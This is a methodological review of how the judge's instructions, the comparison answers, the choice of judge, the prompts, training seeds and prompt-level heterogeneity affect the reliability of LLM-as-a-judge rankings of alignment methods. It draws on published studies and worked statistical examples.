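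Most reversals were among models in the middle of the ranking. When Zhang resampled the requests, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed places between at least two wordings in 84% of resamples. Sonnet was also the judge, which makes its rank harder to trust. Of the models at the two extremes, only DeepSeek was fully stable, although Zhang describes both as stable. MiniMax had the lowest rate, or tied for it, under all 12 wordings, but its order with GPT-4.1 reversed in 52% of resamples.

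The effect of the wording also depended heavily on the type of request. Harmful rates varied by 39.6 points across wordings for copyright requests, which make up a quarter of HarmBench, and by at most 5.4 points in any other category. A prompt set without copyright requests would have made the judge look much more consistent.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) made smaller changes in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They paraphrased the judge's instructions, had human reviewers check that the meaning stayed the same, and ranked four models with each of five versions. Average tau was 1.00 and 0.80 on two sets of conversations scored with MT-Bench's instructions, 0.83 on another dialogue test and 0.64 on summaries. On SQuAD v2, where the judge rates the correctness of answers to factual questions, it was 0.18, and Qwen's model ranged from first to last across the five versions.

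The most objective task had the least stable ranking, even though the judges' individual scores were more consistent on correctness, with an average agreement of 0.47 (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), than with MT-Bench's instructions, at 0.28. A likely explanation is that the four models were nearly equal on SQuAD, so small shifts in scores reordered them, while larger shifts on the conversations affected all the models alike. The tau of 0.18 is also a rough figure, because it comes from only six pairs of models and 100 samples at a time.

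Alignment methods that share a base model are probably more like Zhang's middle-ranked models than those at the top or bottom, so their order may be less stable than the average tau of 0.89 suggests. But changing the judge's instructions does not always favour one method. When Karouzos and colleagues told their judge to penalize jargon, the SFT and DPO models' scores fell by about the same amount, so the instruction mainly made the judge stricter.

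### The comparison answer

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard each compare every method with one fixed set of answers. The choice of those answers would not affect the ranking if the methods' relative strengths were the same on every prompt and the judge's preferences were transitive, meaning that a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 models on AlpacaEval's prompts. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, preferences among three models were inconsistent on 4.0% of prompts when the models differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when they were similar. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker judge, preferences were inconsistent on 21% to 23% of prompts. Position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of the order in which the answers appear, caused some of the inconsistency.

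When results were averaged over all the prompts, no three models formed a cycle in which each beat the next, but the size of a lead depended on the opponent. GPT-4 Turbo drew with GPT-4o head to head, but it won 72% of the time against Claude 3 Opus, while GPT-4o won only 68%. When each of the 20 models in turn supplied the comparison answers, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. An average of 61% kept the same rank between any two choices of comparison model.

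Xu, Ruis and colleagues attribute this instability to non-transitive preferences, but a perfectly consistent judge could produce some of it. Suppose that the Bradley-Terry model holds on every prompt, that half the prompts are about code and half are chat, and that A has a quality of 2 on code and 0 on chat, while B has the reverse. One comparison model has a quality of 1 on code and 4 on chat, and another has 4 on code and 1 on chat. The win rates are then:

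| Comparison model | A on code | A on chat | A overall | B on code | B on chat | B overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong at chat | 73% | 2% | 37% | 27% | 12% | 19% |
| Strong at code | 12% | 27% | 19% | 2% | 73% | 37% |

A and B tie when compared directly. Against the model that is strong at chat, both lose on nearly all the chat prompts, so the code prompts decide the ranking and A ranks higher. B ranks higher when the other model is used for comparison. Changing the comparison answers therefore acts like changing the mix of prompts, because it changes which prompts can separate the methods.

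One way to remove the dependence on a single opponent is to compare every model with every other and fit a Bradley-Terry model to the results. In the 20-model test, this raised tau with Chatbot Arena from 0.82 to 0.86, with length control in both cases. Nine methods would need 36 comparisons instead of nine, and the ranking would still depend on which models take part.

### Judges related to the training data

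The judge may also resemble the model that labelled the training data. GPT-4 supplied the ratings behind UltraFeedback's preference pairs, and Meng and colleagues trained their Llama 3 and Mistral base models on those pairs before using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. If the two GPT-4 models favour similar responses, every method would score higher relative to the SFT model, because all of them learned from the same labels. The order of the methods could change only if some learned to produce those responses more fully than others.

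Meng and colleagues' tests of DPO suggest that the labels can have such an effect. In their UltraFeedback training data for the Mistral base model, the preferred answers tended to be longer. Adding SimPO's length normalization to DPO raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 21.0%. For Mistral instruct, a small ranking model called PairRM chose between the model's own answers, and the preferred and rejected answers were similar in length. There, the same change lowered the win rate from 26.8% to 21.7%. The starting models also differ, so the labels may not be the only cause.

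Changing only the labeller gives a more direct comparison. For Llama 3 instruct, Meng and colleagues replaced PairRM with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, and retrained the methods. On the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, KTO gained 1.0 point and ORPO gained 9.6, so KTO went from 4.6 points ahead of ORPO to 4.0 behind. Each gap is a little over 2 standard errors, not counting variation between training runs. SimPO stayed first on AlpacaEval 2 but lost its lead on Arena-Hard, where it scored 36.5% to IPO's 36.6%. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers both times, so these changes came from training rather than the judge.

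The risk is greatest when a model learns to satisfy the judge at the expense of other abilities, as in Oh and colleagues' experiments with a weak reward model. An unrelated judge or human raters can help detect this. Meng and colleagues entered a Gemma 2 model trained with SimPO in Chatbot Arena, where it ranked 25th and the original model ranked 36th. Those votes show that people preferred the SimPO model to the original, but not that SimPO beats DPO, because the DPO version wasn't tested there.

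## How much do prompts, judges, responses and training runs each add to the uncertainty?

Generalizability theory, a method from educational measurement, puts the uncertainty from prompts, judges, responses and training runs on one scale. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that the theory estimates how far a score obtained under one set of conditions generalizes to other conditions the researcher would have accepted equally. For example, a team that used 500 prompts and GPT-4.1 as the judge would usually have been equally willing to use 500 similar prompts and another capable judge. If a test with those substitutes could easily have ranked the methods differently, the original result is weak evidence.

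### The parts of a score

Suppose that a team trains each method with $S$ seeds. Every resulting model writes $R$ responses to each of $P$ prompts, and $J$ judges score them all. The score that judge $j$ gives to response $r$ on prompt $p$, from the model trained with method $m$ and seed $k$, is a sum of effects:

$$X_{mkprj} = \mu + a_m + b_p + s_j + c_{pj} + t_{mk} + u_{mp} + g_{mj} + v_{mpj} + e_{mkprj}$$

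Here $\mu$ is the overall average. The other terms are as follows:

| Term | Meaning | Part in A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| $a_m$ | The method's average advantage | The difference that the team wants to estimate |
| $b_p$ | How high answers to this prompt score in general | Cancels |
| $s_j$ | The judge's leniency | Cancels |
| $c_{pj}$ | The judge's extra leniency on this prompt | Cancels |
| $t_{mk}$ | The luck of one training run | Remains |
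| $u_{mp}$ | The method's particular strength on this prompt | Remains |
| $g_{mj}$ | The judge's extra credit for this method | Remains |
| $v_{mpj}$ | The judge's extra credit for this method on this prompt | Remains |
| $e_{mkprj}$ | The residual, including chance in the response and in the judging | Remains |

The terms $b_p$ and $c_{pj}$ cancel just as leniency does, because both methods face the same prompts and judges. With bars for averages, the difference is

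$$\bar X_A - \bar X_B = (a_A - a_B) + (\bar t_A - \bar t_B) + (\bar u_A - \bar u_B) + (\bar g_A - \bar g_B) + (\bar v_A - \bar v_B) + (\bar e_A - \bar e_B)$$

The average of $n$ independent effects with variance $\sigma^2$ has variance $\sigma^2/n$. A's average contains $S$ seed effects, $P$ method-by-prompt effects, $J$ method-by-judge effects, $PJ$ three-way effects and $SPRJ$ residuals. If all of these are independent, their variances add up, and B's average contributes the same amount again:

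$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X_A - \bar X_B) = 2\left(\frac{\sigma_t^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_g^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_v^2}{PJ} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{SPRJ}\right)$$

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Only the five components in the bracket can change a ranking. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* calls their sum relative error. Absolute error also includes the effects that raise or lower every score together. It matters when a team compares its score with one from a paper that used different prompts or a different judge, because prompt difficulty and judge leniency then no longer cancel out.

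For simplicity, the derivation assumes that the components are equally large for both methods and that the methods' training runs are independent, even if they use the same seeds. It also assumes that prompts are independent draws. If prompts from one domain tend to favour the same method, 500 prompts carry less information than 500 unrelated ones. Another assumption is that a training run shifts all of a model's scores equally, which rules out a run that is good at mathematics and bad at advice. Finally, the derivation shrinks the residual with the number of judges, as if each judge scored fresh responses. When the judges all score the same stored responses, the part of the residual due to chance in the responses shrinks only with $SPR$.

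### A worked case

Suppose that the standard deviation is 2 points for training seeds, 30 for the method-by-prompt interaction and 2 for the method-by-judge interaction, and ignore the other two components. With one seed, one judge and 500 prompts, the variance of the difference is 2 × (4 + 900/500 + 4) = 19.6, so the standard error is 4.4 points. Other designs give these results:

| Seeds per method | Judges | Prompts | Standard error (points) |
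|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 500 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 5,000 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 500 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 4 | 500 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 4 | 500 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 4 | 5,000 | 2.0 |

The method-by-prompt standard deviation is 15 times as large as either of the other two, but it adds the least uncertainty in the first design because the test averages over 500 prompts and uses only one seed and one judge. Using ten times as many prompts would therefore lower the standard error by less than a tenth, and no number of prompts can bring it below 4.0. With five seeds and four judges, adding prompts becomes worthwhile again.

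The 30 points for each method are realistic for a test with right and wrong answers. They imply a standard deviation across prompts of 42 points for the difference between two methods, close to the 40 in the earlier example of two prompt sets that disagree. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared models in pairs on many tests and found that the variance of the difference on one question is roughly $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy. At 50% accuracy, the standard deviation is about 50 points for the difference and 35 for each method, including random variation in the responses.

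### Fixed or random prompts

Prompts count as fixed when the claim is about a single benchmark, such as that method A beats method B on AlpacaEval 2. Anyone who repeats that test will use the same 805 prompts, so a method's strengths on them are part of the result and add no uncertainty. If the claim is instead about prompts of this kind in general, the 805 are a random sample, and another sample would have been as good. The error bar should then include the method-by-prompt term.

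Judges and training runs can be fixed or random in the same way. In the first design of the worked case, the standard error depends on the claim as follows:

| Claim | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Model A beats model B on these prompts, according to this judge | 0 |
| Model A beats model B on prompts like these, according to this judge | 1.9 |
| Model A beats model B on prompts like these, according to judges like this one | 3.4 |
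| Method A beats method B on prompts like these, according to judges like this one | 4.4 |

The worked case ignores chance variation in the responses, so the zero does not include it. Benchmark error bars often come from resampling the prompts, and an error bar of that kind supports the second claim. Papers about alignment methods usually make the fourth claim, for which that error bar is less than half as wide as it should be.

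Wang measured how much the distinction matters on tests with answer keys. If the questions are fixed, the only error is prediction noise, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Averaging over repeated answers can remove this noise. If the questions are a random sample, data noise from the choice of questions remains even after averaging. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise, so chance variation in the responses typically accounted for at least 80% of the variance in a comparison of two models.

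If that held in the worked case, ten responses per prompt would cut the prompt term from 1.8 to 0.5. The standard error would fall only from 4.4 to 4.1, because extra responses don't reduce the uncertainty from using one seed and one judge. Repeated responses help far more when the claim is about two particular models and an answer key replaces the judge. In one of Wang's examples, two training runs from the same checkpoint differed by 1.7 standard errors on SWE-bench Verified. Averaging each question's result over five successive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

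Some leaderboards treat their tasks as fixed without making this clear. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, bases its intervals on repeated runs of the same tasks, and for 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models these intervals don't overlap. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treated the tasks as random and also counted variation between harnesses, the software through which a model works on a task. The intervals then overlapped for all 16 pairs. The published intervals are reasonable for a claim about those 89 tasks in that harness, but readers usually take a leaderboard to describe performance more broadly.

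### How much judges and prompts contribute

In published measurements, judges account for much of the uncertainty, but part of this is leniency, which cancels out when the same judge scores both methods. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models answer two benchmarks and judge all the answers, including their own. Each model answered the 80 MT-Bench questions ten times and went through 50 scenarios five times on MindEval, which simulates mental health support sessions. With one response per question and one judge, differences between judges made up more than 94% of the variance in a model's average MT-Bench score.

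Zhu and colleagues analysed each model separately, so their judge component mixes leniency with the model-by-judge interaction. They also report the average score that every judge gave to every model. A standard analysis of variance on those averages separates the two and gives these standard deviations, in rating points:

| Component | MT-Bench (scale 1 to 10) | MindEval (scale 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
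| Differences between models | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Leniency of judges | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Model-by-judge interaction | 0.57 | 0.42 |

On MT-Bench, the interaction between judge and model is nearly as large as the differences between models, and three different models come first depending on the judge. More than half of the interaction involves the weakest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, which rates its own answers 8.0 while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rates them 6.0. Among the three strongest models, the standard deviation of the interaction is only 0.21, but their average scores lie within 0.14 points of each other, so the choice of judge can still determine their order.

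A large interaction doesn't necessarily change the models' ranking. On MindEval, four of the five judges rank the models identically, because the judges mostly disagree about how far apart the models are.

Zhu and colleagues also resampled the MT-Bench scores to see how often a test with fewer judgements would find the same winner as the full panel of five judges. With five judgements per question, a single judge chosen at random named a different winner 51% of the time, and using fifty did not help. Their own procedure, CyclicJudge, rotates the responses among the five judges and needs no more judgements than a single judge does. It named a different winner from the panel 20% of the time with five judgements per question and 0.2% with fifty. However, the panel's own choice could be wrong if all five judges share a preference, and rotation cannot remove that bias.

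*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) estimated the interactions directly, using nine judges' ratings, from 0 to 5, of answers from 42 systems (14 models with three sets of instructions each). For MT-Bench questions, the variance was 0.286 for the system-by-prompt interaction, about 0.029 for the system-by-judge interaction and 0.267 for the three-way interaction. Averaging over all 80 questions with one judge reduces the system-by-prompt variance to 0.004 and the three-way variance to 0.003, but the system-by-judge variance stays at 0.029 and makes up about three-quarters of the relative error. Resampling only the prompts ignores this judge component, and it understated the uncertainty by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8 across four prompt sets.

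The size of the judge component depends on which judges are used and what instructions and reference answers they are given. Anand's panel included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one. Removing these two, which left six current judges, lowered the ratio of the judge interaction to the real differences between systems from 0.67 to 0.25. Replacing Anand's generic instructions with MT-Bench's own rating instructions and reference answers brought a similar improvement.

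In a smaller experiment, Anand asked four judges whether each system's answer was better than GPT-4o mini's, a pairwise comparison like those in AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The system-by-judge interaction had a standard deviation of 3.3 points of win rate. Anand's error estimates imply a standard deviation of about 33 points for the combined error from all sources that shrink with more prompts. Both figures are close to those in the worked case.

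Anand concludes that one judge is enough for this kind of comparison. That holds for the systems in the experiment, whose win rates ranged from 10% to 87%. If alignment methods differed with a standard deviation of 3 points, a judge interaction of 3.3 points would be larger than the real differences. The interaction may be smaller for methods that share a base model, but Anand did not test any.

The order of the two answers also adds to the uncertainty. A system's win rate was 8.6 points higher when its answer came first. Because this advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points, it does not cancel out unless the judge compares each pair in both orders.

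Messing's percentages describe the uncertainty in an average score, so they don't directly show which source matters most for a ranking. Three judges assessed 141 answers from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety test. The judges' overall strictness contributed 43.8% of the variance, their disagreements about particular answers 16.7%, and the wording of their instructions less than 0.5%. The effect of overall strictness cancels when the same judges score every model. The disagreements could change the ranking if they concentrate on one model's answers, but Messing acknowledges that the analysis does not isolate interactions between the tested model and the judge.

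On MMLU, which needs no judge, about 80% of the variance came from differences between questions, largely because some questions are harder than others for all the models. The question-by-model interaction, which can reorder the models, contributed 10.5%, and the wording of the prompt contributed 2.7%. These shares depend heavily on which conditions Messing included. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses to it were cut off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share for wording to 70%.

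If the uncertainty from the choice of judge is ignored, a larger test can be more misleading, because more data narrows the interval around one judge's result. Messing simulated comparisons on Chatbot Arena conversations with one judge and one wording of its instructions. With 2,000 conversations, the nominal 95% intervals contained the average result over three judges and five wordings only 78% of the time.

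Variation between repeated judgements by the same judge adds much less uncertainty. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models rate the same two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times. Differences between questions made up 55.3% of the variance in the ratings, and variation between repeated ratings made up the other 44.7%. This split does not include a method's interaction with prompts or judges. The variation between repeated ratings belongs to the residual, and its standard deviation falls from 0.60 rating points for a single rating to 0.03 for an average over 500 prompts.

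When Yagubyan asked the judges to pick a winner instead, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's usual choice. Because errors in opposite directions cancel, this flip rate gives the win rate a standard deviation of at most 3.4 points on 100 prompts and 1.5 points on 500. Yagubyan infers that about 14 verdicts in a 100-question benchmark would be wrong, which could reverse the ranking of models up to 10 points apart, but this does not account for the cancellation. The two judges' usual choices matched on only 22 of the 29 questions. This disagreement is harder to remove than the flips, because asking the same judge again does not affect it.

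### How much training runs contribute

No published study appears to break down variation in scores by alignment method, training seed, prompt and judge together. The studies of judges use finished models, so they count chance variation between training runs as part of the real difference between models. Li comes closest on the training side, with three seeds for each of five methods at 1.5 billion parameters, but used a test with an answer key and did not separate variation between seeds from the interaction between method and prompt. In Li's original runs, the code did not pass the seed to the component that orders the training data, so most offline methods produced identical models every time and seed variation appeared to be zero. Li found the error and retrained the five methods with working seeds.

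Studies that measured seed variation alone report very different amounts of it. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), DPO and a new variant had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points over three seeds, which hardly matters given the variant's lead of about 4 points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) found much more variation when they fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek. Its scores on the same 1,000 questions were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point range is more than twice the ±3.4-point margin they attribute to the choice of questions.

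Applying these two results to the worked case, with one seed, one judge and 500 prompts, gives a standard error of 3.5 points if the seed standard deviation is 0.5 points, and 7.1 points if it is 4.4. Standard deviations estimated from three runs are rough. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect that their result reflects an occasional failed run more than steady variation between runs, in which case a standard deviation describes it poorly.

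Seed variation may also differ by method, contrary to the assumption of equal components. *CaveBench* (2026) reports two runs each of SimPO and KTO on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. On its reasoning questions, both SimPO runs scored 57.2%, and the KTO runs scored 47.8% and 50.3%. Two runs are too few to show that SimPO is more stable. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) gives broader evidence from five sequences of training steps, each applied to three base models with three seeds. The typical standard deviation of one political agreement score ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the base model and the training. DPO generally made the results less sensitive to the seed.

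Scores can also differ between training runs more on some kinds of prompts than on others. The two KTO runs in *CaveBench* scored 35.0% and 41.5% on questions with four events, but both scored 14.5% on questions with six. The weakest of the Greek runs scored 35.6% on logic questions, while the other two scored at least 54%. A prompt set with more logic questions would have shown even more variation between seeds, and one without them would have hidden much of it.

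Using the same seeds for both methods can cancel some of this variation. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares GRPO with a new method, VEPO, on three shared seeds and six mathematics tests. At 1.5 billion parameters, the standard deviation over seeds was 0.46 points for GRPO and 0.60 for VEPO. If the runs were independent, the standard deviation of VEPO's lead would be about 0.76 points. Its actual leads were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.17. At 7 billion parameters, the leads also varied less than half as much as they would if the runs were independent. Three pairs of runs give only a rough estimate, but they suggest that the formula for independent runs overstates the seed component when methods share seeds.

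*Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much the score varies across the last few checkpoints of a single run, which takes far less compute than training the model repeatedly. For the Greek model, however, this would not have shown that another seed scored 8 points lower.

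## Does a method help on some prompts and hurt on others?

An average win rate doesn't show whether a method helps on some prompts and hurts on others. If method A beats method B on 55% of prompts, A might have a 55% chance of winning on every prompt, or it might always win on 55% of them and always lose on the rest. In the first case A is the better choice for any prompt, but in the second B is better for 45% of them.

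A method might have a 55% chance of winning on every prompt, or it might always win on 55% of prompts and always lose on the rest. With one judgement per prompt, both cases produce about 55 wins in 100. A second, independent judgement of every prompt distinguishes them, because the two judgements agree with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% in the first case and always agree in the second.

Most real comparisons probably lie somewhere in between. If A's chance of winning has mean $m$ and variance $V$ across prompts, then

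$$P(\text{two judgements agree}) = 1 - 2m(1-m) + 2V$$

A 55% win rate with 55% agreement gives $V = 0.0225$, or a standard deviation of 15 points. If the win chances are roughly normally distributed across prompts, B is the better method on about 37% of them. With 500 prompts, the agreement rate has a standard error of 2.2 points, so a spread of 15 points is about the smallest that two judgements per prompt can detect.

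The judgements are independent only if both models write new answers each time. If the judge sees the same two answers again, it may pick the same one because that answer happened to come out well.

### Estimating the effect on each prompt

The per-prompt effect is the expected difference in score between two methods, A and B, on one prompt. To estimate it, an experimenter has both models answer the prompt several times, compares the answers in pairs and averages the results. These raw averages exaggerate the differences between prompts. If A's true chance of winning is 55% on every prompt and each prompt gets ten comparisons, A will still lose more often than it wins on about 26% of prompts.

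The remedy is to subtract the variance that noise alone would produce. Boos, Brownie and Zhang (1996), in *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction*, do this for treatment effects in groups of patients. For $n$ prompts with $R$ comparisons each, where $\hat p_i$ is A's share of wins on prompt $i$ and $\bar p$ is the average share, the same idea gives

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (\hat p_i - \bar p)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}{R-1}$$

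If the result is negative, the estimate is zero. In the example with a true spread of 15 points and ten comparisons per prompt, the first term would be about 0.045 and the second about 0.0225, so half of the visible variation is noise.

Each prompt's estimate should then shrink toward the average by the same proportion. If A wins 2 of 10 comparisons on a prompt, the best estimate of its chance of winning there is 37.5%, halfway between 20% and the overall 55%.

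Counting the prompts on which B seems better is still an unreliable way to estimate how often it is better. In this example, B is truly better on 37% of prompts, but about 41% of the raw estimates and 32% of the shrunken ones favour it. It is better to calculate the share from the average effect and the estimated spread, as Boos and colleagues do. If effects are normally distributed and their standard deviation equals the average effect, 16% are negative. If the standard deviation is twice the average effect, 31% are negative.

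A split-half check tests whether the effects are real. The experimenter divides each prompt's ten comparisons into two halves of five, with no answers in common, and correlates the halves' win shares across prompts. The expected correlation is about 0.33 in this example and zero if prompts make no difference. Using a different judge for each half keeps preferences peculiar to one judge from affecting the correlation. If the claim is about methods, the halves should also use different training seeds, so that strengths peculiar to one training run don't affect it either.

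### Differences in size and differences in sign

The difference between two methods can vary a lot across prompts without changing sign. If method A leads method B by 8 points on code and 2 points on chat, no mix of code and chat prompts can put B first. Statisticians call this a quantitative interaction. In a qualitative interaction, A leads on one kind of prompt and B on another.

*Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* warns against the common mistake of inferring that two groups differ because a result is significant in one but not in the other. Suppose method A leads method B by 4 points on code and 2 points on chat, each with a standard error of 1.8. Only the lead on code is significant, but the difference between the two leads is 2 points with a standard error of 2.5, which is no evidence that the true leads differ. *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions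 with Applications to Precision Medicine* (Hudson and Shojaie, 2020) adds that the usual kind of test can never establish that there is an effect in one group and none in the other, because data cannot show that an effect is exactly zero.

The standard test for a change of sign is the Gail-Simon test, published in 1985. For two separate groups, the effects differ in sign at the 5% level if the two estimates have opposite signs and each is more than 1.64 standard errors from zero (Miller, Molinari and Stoye, 2024, *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters*). CPO's lead over DPO on GSM8K and its deficit on ARC pass this test if the questions are treated as the only source of random variation, but fail it if variation between training runs is included.

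With $G$ groups, the test adds up the evidence in each direction. If $D_g$ is the estimated effect in group $g$ and $s_g$ its standard error, then

$$Q^+ = \sum_{D_g>0} \frac{D_g^2}{s_g^2}, \qquad Q^- = \sum_{D_g<0} \frac{D_g^2}{s_g^2}, \qquad Q = \min(Q^+, Q^-)$$

$$p = \sum_{h=1}^{G-1} \binom{G-1}{h} \frac{1}{2^{G-1}}\, P(\chi^2_h > Q)$$

where $\chi^2_h$ is a chi-square variable with $h$ degrees of freedom. Taking the smaller sum means that strong evidence in one direction cannot make up for weak evidence in the other.

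Gail and Simon's example compares two breast cancer treatments in four groups of patients. The differences in three-year disease-free survival were +16.3, −11.4, −4.7 and −15.1 points, with standard errors of 7.9, 6.9, 6.1 and 5.5. These give $Q^+ = 4.3$ and $Q^- = 10.9$, and a p-value of 0.088. *Simultaneous directional inference* (Heller and Solari, 2023) reports a p-value of 0.040 on the same data from a newer test, which uses the data to choose which direction to test in each group and then corrects for that choice. In simulations, *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (2017) found that this kind of correction makes sign changes easier to detect.

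The Gail-Simon test often misses real sign changes. Boos and colleagues consider a trial with ten equal groups, large enough to detect the average effect 80% of the time. If two groups have an effect as large as the average but in the opposite direction, the test finds the sign change less than 35% of the time. With two groups, the test is also very conservative when both effects are close to zero, as they often are between alignment methods. If neither group has a true effect, it gives a false alarm only 0.5% of the time instead of the nominal 5%. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that one method is better in every group.

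### Results by prompt author

Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, provide a rare breakdown of human judgements by who wrote the prompts and who assessed the answers. They wanted an Arabic-English model to follow a framework drawn from Islamic ethics, theology and law. From the same 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, they trained three versions, all with SFT followed by DPO:

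- Baseline used only general training data.
- SFT-Only added about 2,800 expert-curated example answers to the SFT stage.
- SFT+DPO added those examples and about 5,400 expert preference pairs.

The study therefore compares training data, with the training procedure held fixed. Three team leads each wrote 50 test prompts, and each of them assessed the answers to all 150 without knowing which model wrote them. They could prefer one answer, call a tie or fail both. The table shows the number of wins for each model, out of 149 or 150 judgements per author:

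| Author of the prompts | SFT-Only – Baseline | SFT+DPO – Baseline | SFT+DPO – SFT-Only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lead | 120 – 10 | 106 – 11 | 46 – 45 |
| Second lead | 50 – 31 | 44 – 24 | 40 – 29 |
| Third lead | 61 – 24 | 55 – 22 | 40 – 20 |

In each column, the same model is ahead on all three authors' prompts, so there is no sign change to test, but the margins differ. SFT-Only beats Baseline by 73 points on the first lead's prompts and by 13 on the second's. These two margins differ by more than 4 standard errors, even if the three judgements of each prompt count as one.

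The reason is unclear. The first lead's team wrote about half of the training prompts, the second's wrote a third and the third's wrote a sixth, so the amount of training data does not explain the order. Answer length may matter, since longer answers tended to win and SFT-Only's answers averaged 340 words, compared with 152 for Baseline's.

Splitting the results by assessor as well gives nine groups of about 50 judgements. Both newly trained models beat Baseline in all nine. The narrowest result was 38% to 34%, with 95% intervals of 26% to 52% and 22% to 48%. The comparison between SFT+DPO and SFT-Only is less consistent:

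| Author | Assessor | SFT+DPO better (95% interval) | SFT-Only better (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 12% (6–24) | 10% (4–21) |
| First | Second | 34% (22–48) | 34% (22–48) |
| First | Third | 46% (33–60) | 46% (33–60) |
| Second | First | 8% (3–19) | 6% (2–16) |
| Second | Second | 32% (21–46) | 28% (18–42) |
| Second | Third | 40% (28–54) | 24% (14–37) |
| Third | First | 10% (4–21) | 16% (8–29) |
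| Third | Second | 46% (33–60) | 10% (4–21) |
| Third | Third | 24% (14–37) | 14% (7–26) |

Two assessors read the same answers to the third lead's prompts. The first preferred SFT-Only by 8 wins to 5, while the second preferred SFT+DPO by 23 to 5. The first assessor's preference is 0.8 standard errors from zero, so this is not good evidence of a change in direction. Sencar and colleagues write that the direction was the same for all three assessors, but over all 150 prompts the first assessor chose SFT-Only 16 times and SFT+DPO 15 times.

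The assessors' agreement on particular prompts was also low, at 0.18 beyond chance for SFT-Only against Baseline and 0.04 for SFT+DPO against SFT-Only. Part of the disagreement comes from a difference in strictness. When comparing SFT+DPO with SFT-Only, the first assessor failed both answers 29% of the time, and the second did so less than 1% of the time. Still, the judgements provide almost no evidence that particular prompts reliably favour either method.

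### Predicting a ranking for each prompt

Much larger datasets show that model rankings vary by prompt. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, trained a language model on up to 1.5 million votes from Chatbot Arena. The model takes a prompt and outputs a Bradley-Terry score for each of 130 models, producing a leaderboard for that prompt.

These leaderboards predicted the winner much better on 41,507 held-out votes than the average leaderboard did. Chance patterns in the training votes would not help to predict new votes, so the differences between prompts are real. But better prediction alone does not prove that different models lead on different prompts, because one model could lead on every prompt, by a lot on some and by a little on others.

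A second experiment gives stronger evidence that differences between models change sign across prompts. Frick and colleagues built routers that send each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score, and entered them in Chatbot Arena. If one model were best on every prompt, no router could beat it. All four routers scored higher than the best single model available to them. The top router scored 1,389 points against 1,364, a lead that corresponds to winning about 54% of decided votes. The largest router also beat every model it could choose from on LiveBench, where the questions have known answers, so the gain does not depend only on voters' tastes.

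In the predicted leaderboards, for example, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini ranks above GPT-4o on arithmetic but below it on suspenseful horror stories.

This is good evidence of heterogeneity between models from different developers, but not between alignment methods that share a base model. Repeating the analysis for such methods would take much more data than comparisons of them usually have. Each model in the training set appears in about 23,000 votes on average, whereas a typical comparison of methods has fewer than a thousand judgements per method.

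### Rankings that depend on a few votes

Chatbot Arena's overall ranking can also change when very few votes are missing. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. They estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones and recalculated the scores exactly. These are some of their results:

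| Dataset | Judge | Votes removed | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-Bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, one version of GPT-4 surprisingly lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those votes moves it past another version of GPT-4 into first place.

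Two votes can decide the order only if the scores are almost equal, so this result shows that the two versions are nearly tied. It does not show that they have different strengths. Huang and colleagues found that rankings were most sensitive where the scores were closest. They attribute MT-Bench's stability to its expert judges and carefully designed questions, but wider gaps between its six models' scores may also explain it.

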